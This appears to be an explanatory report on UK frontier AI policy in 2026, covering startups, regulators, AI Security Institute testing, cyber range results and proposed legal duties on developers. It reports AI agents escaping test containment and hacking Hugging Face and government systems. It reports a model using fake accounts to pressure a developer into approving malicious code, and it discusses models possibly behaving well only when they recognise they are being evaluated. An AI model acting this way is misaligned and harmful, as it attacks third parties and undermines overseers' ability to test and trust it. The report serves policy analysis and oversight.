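# Frontier AI policy in the United Kingdom: helping startups and managing societal risk

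## Who builds frontier AI and who governs it in Britain

The United Kingdom has no Act of Parliament specifically for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It relies on older laws, the regulators who enforce them, and voluntary agreements with the companies that make these models to let a government body test them. Nearly all of these companies are American or Chinese. British ministers want to help AI startups grow and to protect the public from societal risk, meaning harm to people other than a model's maker and its customers, such as fraud, abuse, cyberattacks and loss of control. There has been disagreement since at least 2024 over whether voluntary agreements can protect the public or whether Parliament should impose duties on the companies.

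### Models, developers and deployers

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), uses the term "foundation model" for a model that learns from a large amount of data, performs a wide range of tasks competently and can be built into many different products. Frontier models are the strongest foundation models at any given time, so a model that counted as frontier last year may no longer do so.

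A developer trains a model, and a deployer puts it to use in a product or service. For example, if a small company in Leeds sells doctors a program that drafts referral letters by sending each request to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, then Anthropic is the developer and the Leeds company is a deployer. Some companies are both, such as OpenAI, which trains the GPT models and runs ChatGPT.

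A developer's control over a model depends on how it releases the model. Customers use a closed model through the developer's own service, so the developer can fix it, withdraw it or decline to offer it in a particular country. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers set during training) and run the model themselves, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The best-known Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the Business Committee from here on), which scrutinises the business department, reports in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights. The committee expects such models to spread quickly because they are cheap and easy to access, so foreign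 systems could become deeply embedded in the British economy. A British firm can build on one of these models without dealing with the company that trained it.

The same report describes most of the leading developers as outside the United Kingdom's jurisdictional reach. Their headquarters are abroad, but Parliament can still set conditions on the AI they sell in Britain. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, makes this argument, as reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). Such conditions are harder to enforce against a company with few staff or assets in the country, and the company might prefer to stop selling there.

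### What Britain does and does not build

Most frontier AI is built outside Britain, with Google DeepMind the large exception. It was founded in London in 2010, still has its headquarters there, and works on Google's Gemini models. But Google bought it in 2014, so an American company has the final say over its models. Britain has the researchers and some of the leadership, but no frontier developer of its own.

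At the Labour Party conference in autumn 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to develop a frontier language model, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop one in the country anyway (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Narayan also said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could outmanoeuvre human control, and saw no point in a "bill for the sake of doing a bill".

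The legal half of that argument is weak. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train on material that it owns or has a licence to use. If it copies other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, generally in the civil courts, but the copying is unlikely to be a crime. Developers in Britain therefore face a large bill for licences and a risk of litigation. Those may well be enough to send training abroad, but unlike a ban, they would not stop a company with enough money.

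Stability AI shows that a company can be based in Britain but train its models elsewhere. Its head of public policy described it to a House of Lords committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, as "a global AI company based here in the UK". The picture agency Getty Images sued it over the training of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but accepted by the time of the trial that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom, and dropped that part of the claim.

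### Four kinds of British AI firm

"AI startup" covers businesses that a rule on frontier models would affect in quite different ways.

Model startups train their own models. Stability AI is the obvious British example, but it fits loosely within frontier regulation because Stable Diffusion makes images, whereas frontier models are general-purpose. A duty on frontier developers would apply to a model startup only if its models were close to the frontier, or if Parliament defined frontier models broadly enough to include smaller or more specialised ones.

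Application startups, like the imaginary company in Leeds, build products on models that others have made. They are probably the most common kind, because a founder can start with a paid OpenAI or Anthropic account and needs no data centre. A duty on developers would not bind these firms, but it could still affect them if a developer responded by raising its prices or by delaying or withholding new models in Britain.

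Other firms take an open-weight model, train it further on their own data and run the result on machines they control. A hospital supplier might do this to keep patient records off an outside company's servers. These firms have changed the model's parameters, so they are more than deployers, but they did not create its main abilities. Whether a rule covers them depends on how it is worded. A duty tied to the original training would not cover them, while a duty on anyone who releases a modified model could, even if they made only small changes.

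Testing and assurance firms examine other companies' models and sell the findings, or sell the tools for producing them. A rule requiring independent checks would bring them customers, so they stand to gain when they call for stricter rules. The Business Committee thinks Britain could lead the world in exporting this service. The Cabinet Office says in a press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that the United Kingdom has some of the leading organisations in AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system.

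For most British startups, then, the cost of a frontier rule would arrive second-hand, through the foreign companies whose models they use.

### The regulators and the AI Security Institute

Britain mostly regulates AI at the point of use. In January 2026, a minister told the Lords that this was the right approach for "the vast majority of AI", in an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief. Each regulator applies existing law. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act against platforms that carry illegal images, whether a person or a model produced them. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises banks, including those that use AI to decide on loans. None of these regulators is responsible for deciding whether a new general-purpose model is safe to release.

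The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI, but no single body coordinates them. It also found that developers have too much freedom to pass legal liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are in a worse position to spot or prevent the harm. A startup that builds on another company's model can therefore be liable for faults it is poorly placed to find. This suggests that leaving developers alone does not always help startups.

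The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers a new power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly about harm from illegal AI-generated content, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). As of October 2026, ministers had not used it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) fills some of the gaps left by the regulators. It has more than 100 technical specialists and tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, in some cases before release. AISI is not a regulator, and the Business Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a model before the public does, or that a developer will act when the two disagree about the danger. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament, describes several weeks of work with the developers and the American government to "retain" AISI's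 access to the most powerful models before release. The word "retain" suggests that ministers did not take that access for granted.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) used a historical example to argue that laws need expert bodies behind them. Parliament's early laws to protect children in the mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. This is a fair point, but Britain's position on frontier AI is the reverse, since it has inspectors but no Act for them to enforce.

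The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, works alongside AISI. It publishes guidance for organisations that use AI, including advice in August 2026 on how to safely deploy agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

### Ministers and Parliament

Until July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible for most AI policy. Andy Burnham broke it up when he became prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out where its responsibilities went. AISI, AI strategy and responsibility for the public sector's own use of AI moved to the Cabinet Office. Support for innovative firms went to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, under Jonathan Reynolds, and online safety went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media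 and Sport, under Lisa Nandy. Startup support and AISI's testing work are therefore no longer in the same department.

Narayan's post closes part of the gap because it belongs to both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* that Narayan is also the first AI minister to attend Cabinet. Above the departments, an AI Taskforce reports directly to the prime minister. Lord Vallance, who left his post as science minister in the July reshuffle, chairs the taskforce. In November Burnham added a Cabinet committee on AI and became its chair.

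A Cabinet committee consists of ministers and settles policy inside the government, whereas a select committee consists of members of Parliament from several parties. Select committees question ministers and companies in public and publish recommendations. They cannot make law, but the government is expected to reply to their reports. Three select committees matter most for frontier AI policy.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long inquiry into AI on 13 October 2026. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The Commons science committee, under Dame Chi Onwurah, has pressed ministers by letter. In the House of Commons'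 *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), sent on 4 September, she asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws members from both Houses, wants an AI Bill and a new regulator.

### Timeline

- **March 2023:** Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law.
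- **November 2023:** Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and AISI grew out of the commitments made there, as Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament.
- **July 2024:** The first King's Speech of the new Labour government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, in the words that UKTN's *Getting AI legislation right for startups must start with a shared definition* quotes.
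- **January 2025:** The government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, its programme for growth through AI.
- **February 2025:** Ministers changed AISI's name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute.
- **May 2026:** Another King's Speech opened a new session of Parliament, and by mid-October, as Rough records, the government had still not introduced the promised legislation on frontier models.
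- **20 July 2026:** Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, according to Xinhua's *Andy Burnham officially becomes British prime minister* (2026).
- **12 October 2026:** Narayan announced wider use of AI in the government's cyber defences, plans for responding to serious incidents with AI agents, and a review of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (the Cyber Bill).
- **19 October 2026:** Ministers tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Bill, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported.
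- **18 November 2026:** The Business Committee published its report, which lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety.
- **30 November 2026:** Burnham announced the Cabinet committee and a plan to seek an international "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

### Two aims that may or may not conflict

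Governments of both parties have struggled to balance growth and protection. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Viscount Camrose, a minister in the Conservative government, conceded to a Lords committee that the tone of the 2023 white paper had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, but insisted that its content had not. PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) describes Narayan, three years later, as looking for a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism".

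Using estimates from the OECD, a research body for mostly rich countries, the Business Committee says AI could produce up to £38 billion of extra output a year. The figure is based on higher productivity across the whole economy, so most of the gain would come from using AI, regardless of who made it.

The two aims may therefore conflict. If Britain can gain so much from foreign models, it also has a lot to lose should their developers withhold them. Constantin reported that Reynolds argued on the BBC on 6 December 2026 that a legal duty to submit models for independent testing before release would be counter-productive, because Britain might lose access to the most advanced ones. Application startups would be among the first to suffer if that happened. The argument depends on a prediction about how a few American companies, and perhaps their government, would respond to a British law.

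The Business Committee gives a reason why helping startups and managing risk may not conflict. It argues that firms and public bodies will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems have already damaged that trust. On this view, safety rules would help British startups find customers, though this too is a prediction. The argument is strongest for buyers such as hospitals and banks, which must answer for what their suppliers' software does. It is weaker for firms that are holding off on AI because of its price or because their staff don't know how to use it.

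## The societal risks at issue and how Britain tests for them

AI agents that break into government systems are the newest societal risk, and they took up much of Westminster's attention in 2026. Models also harm people in everyday use, when the product works roughly as advertised, and they help people who intend to do damage. Regulators can act on some everyday harm under existing law, and the police and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) deal with attackers. For agents that escape human control, the government relies heavily on AISI's tests.

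### Everyday harm, misuse and loss of control

In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X, after reports that people were using its built-in chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people. This fits better under everyday harm than misuse because, although the users knew what they were asking for, they needed no expertise and were using a consumer product in the ordinary way. Breese gives two other examples, neither specific to Britain: a false intelligence report that could have escalated into war, and damage to mental health. The second is less certain because, although daily AI use is associated with depressive symptoms in the research Breese links to, people who are already unhappy may spend more time with chatbots.

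Deliberate misuse means using a model as a tool for a crime or an attack. On 26 November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, took its online services down after a cyberattack. Payments continued. Burnham told MPs four days later that AI tools had enabled the attack. Martin (2026) noted in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Downing Street's statement was more cautious. Ministers had not explained whether AI helped human hackers or an agent carried out the attack itself, and they had not named a suspect. They inferred the use of AI from the speed and nature of the attack, which is fair evidence of automation but does not identify the model.

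Burnham also said that the NCSC had logged more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (Constantin, 2026, *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*). The NCSC attributes the rise to attackers who take hacking software written for security testers, run it with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones, and target weaknesses that organisations should have fixed already (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). If the NCSC is right, much of the misuse Britain sees today does not depend on the newest models, and testing those models before release will do little to reduce it.

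Biological weapons are the other kind of misuse that worries governments. AISI tests whether models could assist with biological threats, and developers take their own precautions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model sold in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations that want Mythos for legitimate work in those fields must apply for it.

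The Cabinet Office uses "loss of control" for cases where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight. Britain's clearest example comes from AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5. During the test, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

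### Which harms should come first

Breese describes British legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm that people already suffer. Those worried about catastrophe include Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic because AI companies were failing to "act responsibly". Coxon believes that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who lead AISI, are much less certain, but they also want governments to look ahead. In a letter to Burnham dated 29 November, they wrote that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain" about this. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes their reason for not waiting, which is that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may appear only once it is already under way. This is probably the best argument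 for prioritising catastrophic risks, because a government that waits for proof would get it too late. But the same argument could be made about almost any danger that nobody can yet measure. De Zoete and Burnikell do point to something measurable, AI companies' use of their own models to build the next ones. Constantin reports that they cite an Anthropic figure showing that its models led 26% of the company's research in August, under human supervision.

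On the other side, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which wants an AI Bill, found gaps in how regulators and liability rules deal with harm from AI now. People who put present harm first can point to actual victims and check whether a remedy works. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, expects an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find and exploit old vulnerabilities at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If he is right, the remedy would be ordinary security work that many organisations have put off for years.

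When ministers renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. So Britain's most expert body on AI works mainly on misuse and loss of control, while regulators whose main job is something else handle everyday harm.

The dispute is partly a competition for parliamentary time and scarce experts, but some measures would serve both sides. A duty to report incidents, for example, would help regulators tracking fraud and scientists worried about runaway agents. By the autumn of 2026, the distinction between present and future harm had become less clear, because agents were already doing some of the things that people like Coxon had warned about.

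### The incidents that moved politicians

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI has said that Astra, a stronger model it had not yet released, was not involved. In a letter dated 4 September and published by the House of Commons, Dame Chi Onwurah asked Narayan which reporting requirements apply to such an incident and whether they are adequate. She also asked how confident the government was that developers test their models robustly before release.

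*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means. To find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, testers have to give it a chance to use that ability, so a test with weak containment can itself cause a security incident. AISI has the same problem, since the developer whom Mythos 5 pressured was outside the simulation. More testing is therefore safer only if testers can contain the models.

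Reports followed in September and early October that agents from American developers had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. These reports and Coxon's resignation increased the pressure on ministers to legislate. On 12 October the government said it would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, meaning incidents that nearly caused serious harm. It would also consider using the Cyber Bill to protect hospitals and utilities against loss of control. Narayan appealed to developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. On 9 October, President Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

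Prime Minister Burnham responded personally to the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. On 28 November, two days after the department took its services offline, he spoke to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their research. Burnham then ordered an investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The government also promised to amend the Cyber Bill again, with a commitment that it would review whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

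AI was only part of the department's problem. In January 2026, well before the attack, the government admitted that its approach to its own cyber security had failed for years and that it could not meet its target of protecting all its organisations from known vulnerabilities by 2030.

At the same hearing, Burnham proposed four "guardrails" as the basis of an agreement with other countries. Humans should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and everyone should try to keep AI out of the hands of "bad actors". These guardrails address misuse and loss of control much better than everyday harm. Burnham did not announce a British law to enforce them. A few days later, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, added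 to the pressure by calling for testing before release to become the norm (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*).

### How AISI examines a model

In 2025, AISI's website listed its funding as £66 million a year, which is large for a government research body but very small compared with the budgets of the companies it tests. The pace of work has been hard on its staff, some of whom have reportedly gone on sick leave with stress (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*).

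To evaluate a model, AISI needs access to it. During 2025 the government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none of them is legally binding. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and that only legislation could change that. In practice the developer decides which version AISI sees, and when.

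For some tests, AISI uses a version of the model with the safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get, because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. A chatbot that refuses to write attack code may or may not be able to write it. If it is able, anyone who gets round the refusal can use it for hacking. Whether the safeguards would stop a determined user has to be tested separately.

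AISI then sets the model tasks to see whether it can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks or help with biological threats, and how it behaves when it has some freedom to act. Since a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, AISI runs each task several times and counts the successes. It has published its testing software, Inspect, which several other national safety institutes now use.

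AISI's findings reach developers, ministers and the public. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, when developers can still fix them. Its leaders also advise ministers, as in the letter to Burnham. AISI publishes some results, but the public may not see them until after the model is released. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI released it within days, and AISI published its results on 1 December. Four days of testing so close to release can't leave much time for repairs, even if the developer wants to make them.

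AISI can't order a repair or delay a release, and Parliament would have to legislate to give that power to AISI or to a regulator.

AISI and developers sometimes disagree about what a result means. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they had tested, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' awareness of being evaluated. If it came from training, the results suggest that the models will also behave better in use. If the models recognised the test, the results show only that they behave well when they think they are being tested, and AISI would need tests that a model cannot distinguish from real work.

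De Zoete and Burnikell are worried about models that developers use inside their own companies to build the next generation. Better tests shortly before public release would still come late, because by then the developer may have been using the model for months. They also told Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

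### The cyber range results

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI made it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

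The older ranges contained a weak path for the model to find. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberate way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The results below come from that source, Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) and, for the two older ranges, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

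| Range | What it simulates | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | As above | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | As above | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
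| Zero Energy | A company network with strong defences | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | As above | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | As above | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones could easily be luck, because there were so few attempts. The Zero Energy results are much firmer. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all twelve runs, which a model with a 78% success rate would do only about 5% of the time, so its true success rate on this range is very likely above 78%.

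The five-hour run that newspapers emphasised was the quickest, taking 5 hours 18 minutes and costing an estimated $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A small criminal gang could afford a run even at these median costs. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. De Zoete admitted that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

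The models had their cyber safeguards off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the version on sale. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the simulation had no security team and that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The lack of defenders seems the more serious obstacle to applying the results to a real company, because an alert team might well notice an intruder over 15 hours. But plenty of organisations have nobody watching at night, and many are less well protected than Zero Energy was.

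The result also bears on OpenAI's "Critical" warning level. A model can reach this level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", and AISI said its results supported the same rating for both Astra models. The decision to release GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's alone, and the company released it with safeguards.

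The NCSC responded to the test by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. Prompting such warnings is arguably the most useful thing AISI's testing does at present. The testing can't stop a release, but British hospitals, banks and departments can learn from it what attackers may soon be able to do.

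### When Washington asked to go first

That warning system depends on American companies and, as Britain found in September 2026, on the American government. Early that month, it emerged that Anthropic had not given AISI access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

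The exclusion looked bad because it followed AISI's July report on Mythos 5's fake accounts. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had neither explained the exclusion nor linked it to those findings. A more likely explanation emerged later in the month. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the American government test new models before they shared them with AISI. A senior official told reporters that this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic said that access to Mythos 5.1 was at first limited to American organisations and that it was working with the government to widen access.

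The policy does not seem to have excluded AISI every time. De Zoete said in September that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Perhaps American officials had finished with that model first, or perhaps the two companies interpreted the request differently. AISI had access before release to the new model from one of the two leading developers but not the other, and it had no legal means of changing that.

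The White House then reversed its request. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, and the next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, which matches the time from the first report of the request, on 24 September, to the report of its reversal. AISI waited longer for Mythos 5.1, since the press had reported its exclusion by 9 September.

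The November test of GPT-6.2 Astra is good evidence that early access to OpenAI's models has resumed. There is less evidence of this for Anthropic, which released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. AISI's published Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, though AISI says it expects to test other developers' models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted. They want it to do more work that does not depend on seeing models early, such as helping British testing firms become trusted suppliers and researching ways to identify and trace AI agents. That would make AISI more useful if it lost early access again. But to tell ministers what an unreleased model can do, AISI would still need the developer's consent and, judging by what happened in September, Washington's.

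## Whether to put duties on frontier developers into law

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September 2026, ministers could only ask the company to reconsider. People who want an AI Act often cite episodes like this one, but whether an Act would have helped depends on what Parliament put in it.

### Promises, duties and reserve powers

There is no legal penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment. If a developer refuses to keep one, ministers can complain or withhold something the company wants, such as a government contract. Developers have refused before. Several agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to let governments test their models before release, but the following year the Commons science committee found that AISI could not access some of those models (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The committee wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused.

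A statutory duty is an obligation set by Act of Parliament. If a developer refuses to comply, a regulator can fine it or ask a court to order it to obey, and some Acts also let the regulator stop sales of a product.

A reserve power lets a minister impose an obligation later, if it turns out to be needed. Until the minister uses it, a developer can refuse a government request without breaking the law. The power may still change how companies behave, because refusing a request is riskier when the minister can turn it into an order. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 contains a reserve power to make regulations on AI safety, which has not been used.

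A legal duty might not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that it had at first limited the model to American organisations, so a duty to submit models for testing before their British release would not have applied. Parliament could write a wider duty, requiring any company that sells AI in Britain to show AISI its strongest models, wherever it sells them. But the White House wanted to test the model first, so Anthropic could not have satisfied both governments. A duty works much better on a developer that is reluctant because testing is slow or embarrassing than on one whose own government has told it to wait.

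### The bill that Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, the government said only that it would "seek to establish" legislation, and the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary until September 2025, wanted a narrow bill that would make developers' existing agreements on testing legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. In November 2024 he expected to legislate within the next year. The plan had the advantage of affecting very few companies, none of them application startups. But the existing agreements were not written to be enforced. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, developers promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, and a court can do little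 to enforce a promise if the company that made it decides what it means.

The bill did not appear in 2025. That February the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it to align with the Trump administration, and that they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill, covering copyright as well as safety, which would have to wait for the next King's Speech. The speech, in May 2026, did not include the bill. Adding copyright had probably made a bill harder to pass, because it tied a few testing duties to a much larger dispute between developers and the creative industries.

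Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer with his own AI bill, complained in February 2026 that ministers had published neither a draft bill nor a consultation. In *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, he wrote that they had already acknowledged that frontier AI might need targeted legislation.

The reasons ministers have given in public differ from those in the press. They say that regulators should deal with most AI where people use it, and they have not ruled out going further. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's October announcement, but he added that the government would not "look to law alone". Much of what the government offered instead was practical defence. Narayan told MPs that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security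 Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the government's monitoring service has also helped to cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. This work is useful, but it protects the government's own systems and places no duties on developers.

The Guardian reported motives to do with Washington and investment. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer similarly said that Britain "fears impeding growth" and points to Europe as a warning. Neither the reports nor the speech proves what ministers were thinking. But in December 2026 Reynolds, a minister, said openly that Britain might lose access to new models if it passed a testing law. That reason is quite close to the one the press had reported almost two years earlier, that Britain depends on American companies and does not want to upset them.

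Ministers' other stated reason is Narayan's claim that copyright law already bars frontier training in Britain. Lawyers dispute this. Breese quotes Gregor Schmid, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, who considers Getty's case against Stability AI the closest that British courts have come to testing the question, but Getty dropped the part about training. Even if Narayan is right, the law only stops companies from training models in Britain, where people would still use models trained in California and Hangzhou. Copyright law might therefore explain why Britain has no frontier developer of its own, but it doesn't justify leaving foreign developers without duties.

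### The clause in the Cyber Bill

While the promised bill stalled, ministers already had the Cyber Bill before Parliament. They had introduced it in November 2025 to update the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations. These regulations require operators of essential services such as energy, health and drinking water to secure their computer systems and report serious incidents.

It was unclear whether the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* covered AI models. In August 2026, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to one of its definitions. In the published bill papers, they called this a probing amendment, which peers use to make a minister explain what a bill means. They wanted to know whether a "relevant digital service" included large language models and AI agents.

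On 12 October Narayan told MPs that the government was considering how the bill could deal with AI, and a week later ministers tabled a new clause. According to Telecompaper, the clause is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. The same package allows information to be shared abroad only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

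The clause could require a good deal more of developers than sharing lessons. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to test their own models. Ministers could impose sanctions on companies that did not comply. For the most serious breaches of the NIS rules, the bill as introduced allows fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the same ceiling applied to AI, a developer with a turnover of £10 billion could be fined up to £400 million.

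According to Smith, if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the developer could fall within the bill as a "critical supplier", even if the company had built on an open-weight model. The UK government describes a narrower scope in its factsheet, where it says regulators would designate as critical only "the most important suppliers to essential and digital services". On that reading, a power company whose staff draft emails with Claude would not bring Anthropic into scope, but one that let Claude help balance the grid might. The factsheet is probably the better guide to what ministers intend, though a later government could use the power more broadly if the wording allows it.

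Duties on developers would be hard to enforce for open-weight models. A water company can download a Chinese model without signing a contract or telling the developer. British regulators would then be trying to hold a company in Hangzhou responsible for a customer it doesn't know about. They would have far more success regulating the water company. According to the factsheet, the government plans to require operators to manage supply-chain risks through contracts, security checks and continuity plans, which suggests how this could work.

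Ministers have left much of the detail to secondary legislation, which they make under an Act after it has passed. Carla Baker, who directs British policy at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, told Muncaster that mandatory incident reporting will depend on which organisations it covers, what counts as "frontier" and how the rules define an incident. She also wants companies to monitor their agents as they run. An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, and it took months for anyone to detect and disclose it. A duty to report within days is of little use if the company doesn't know about the incident.

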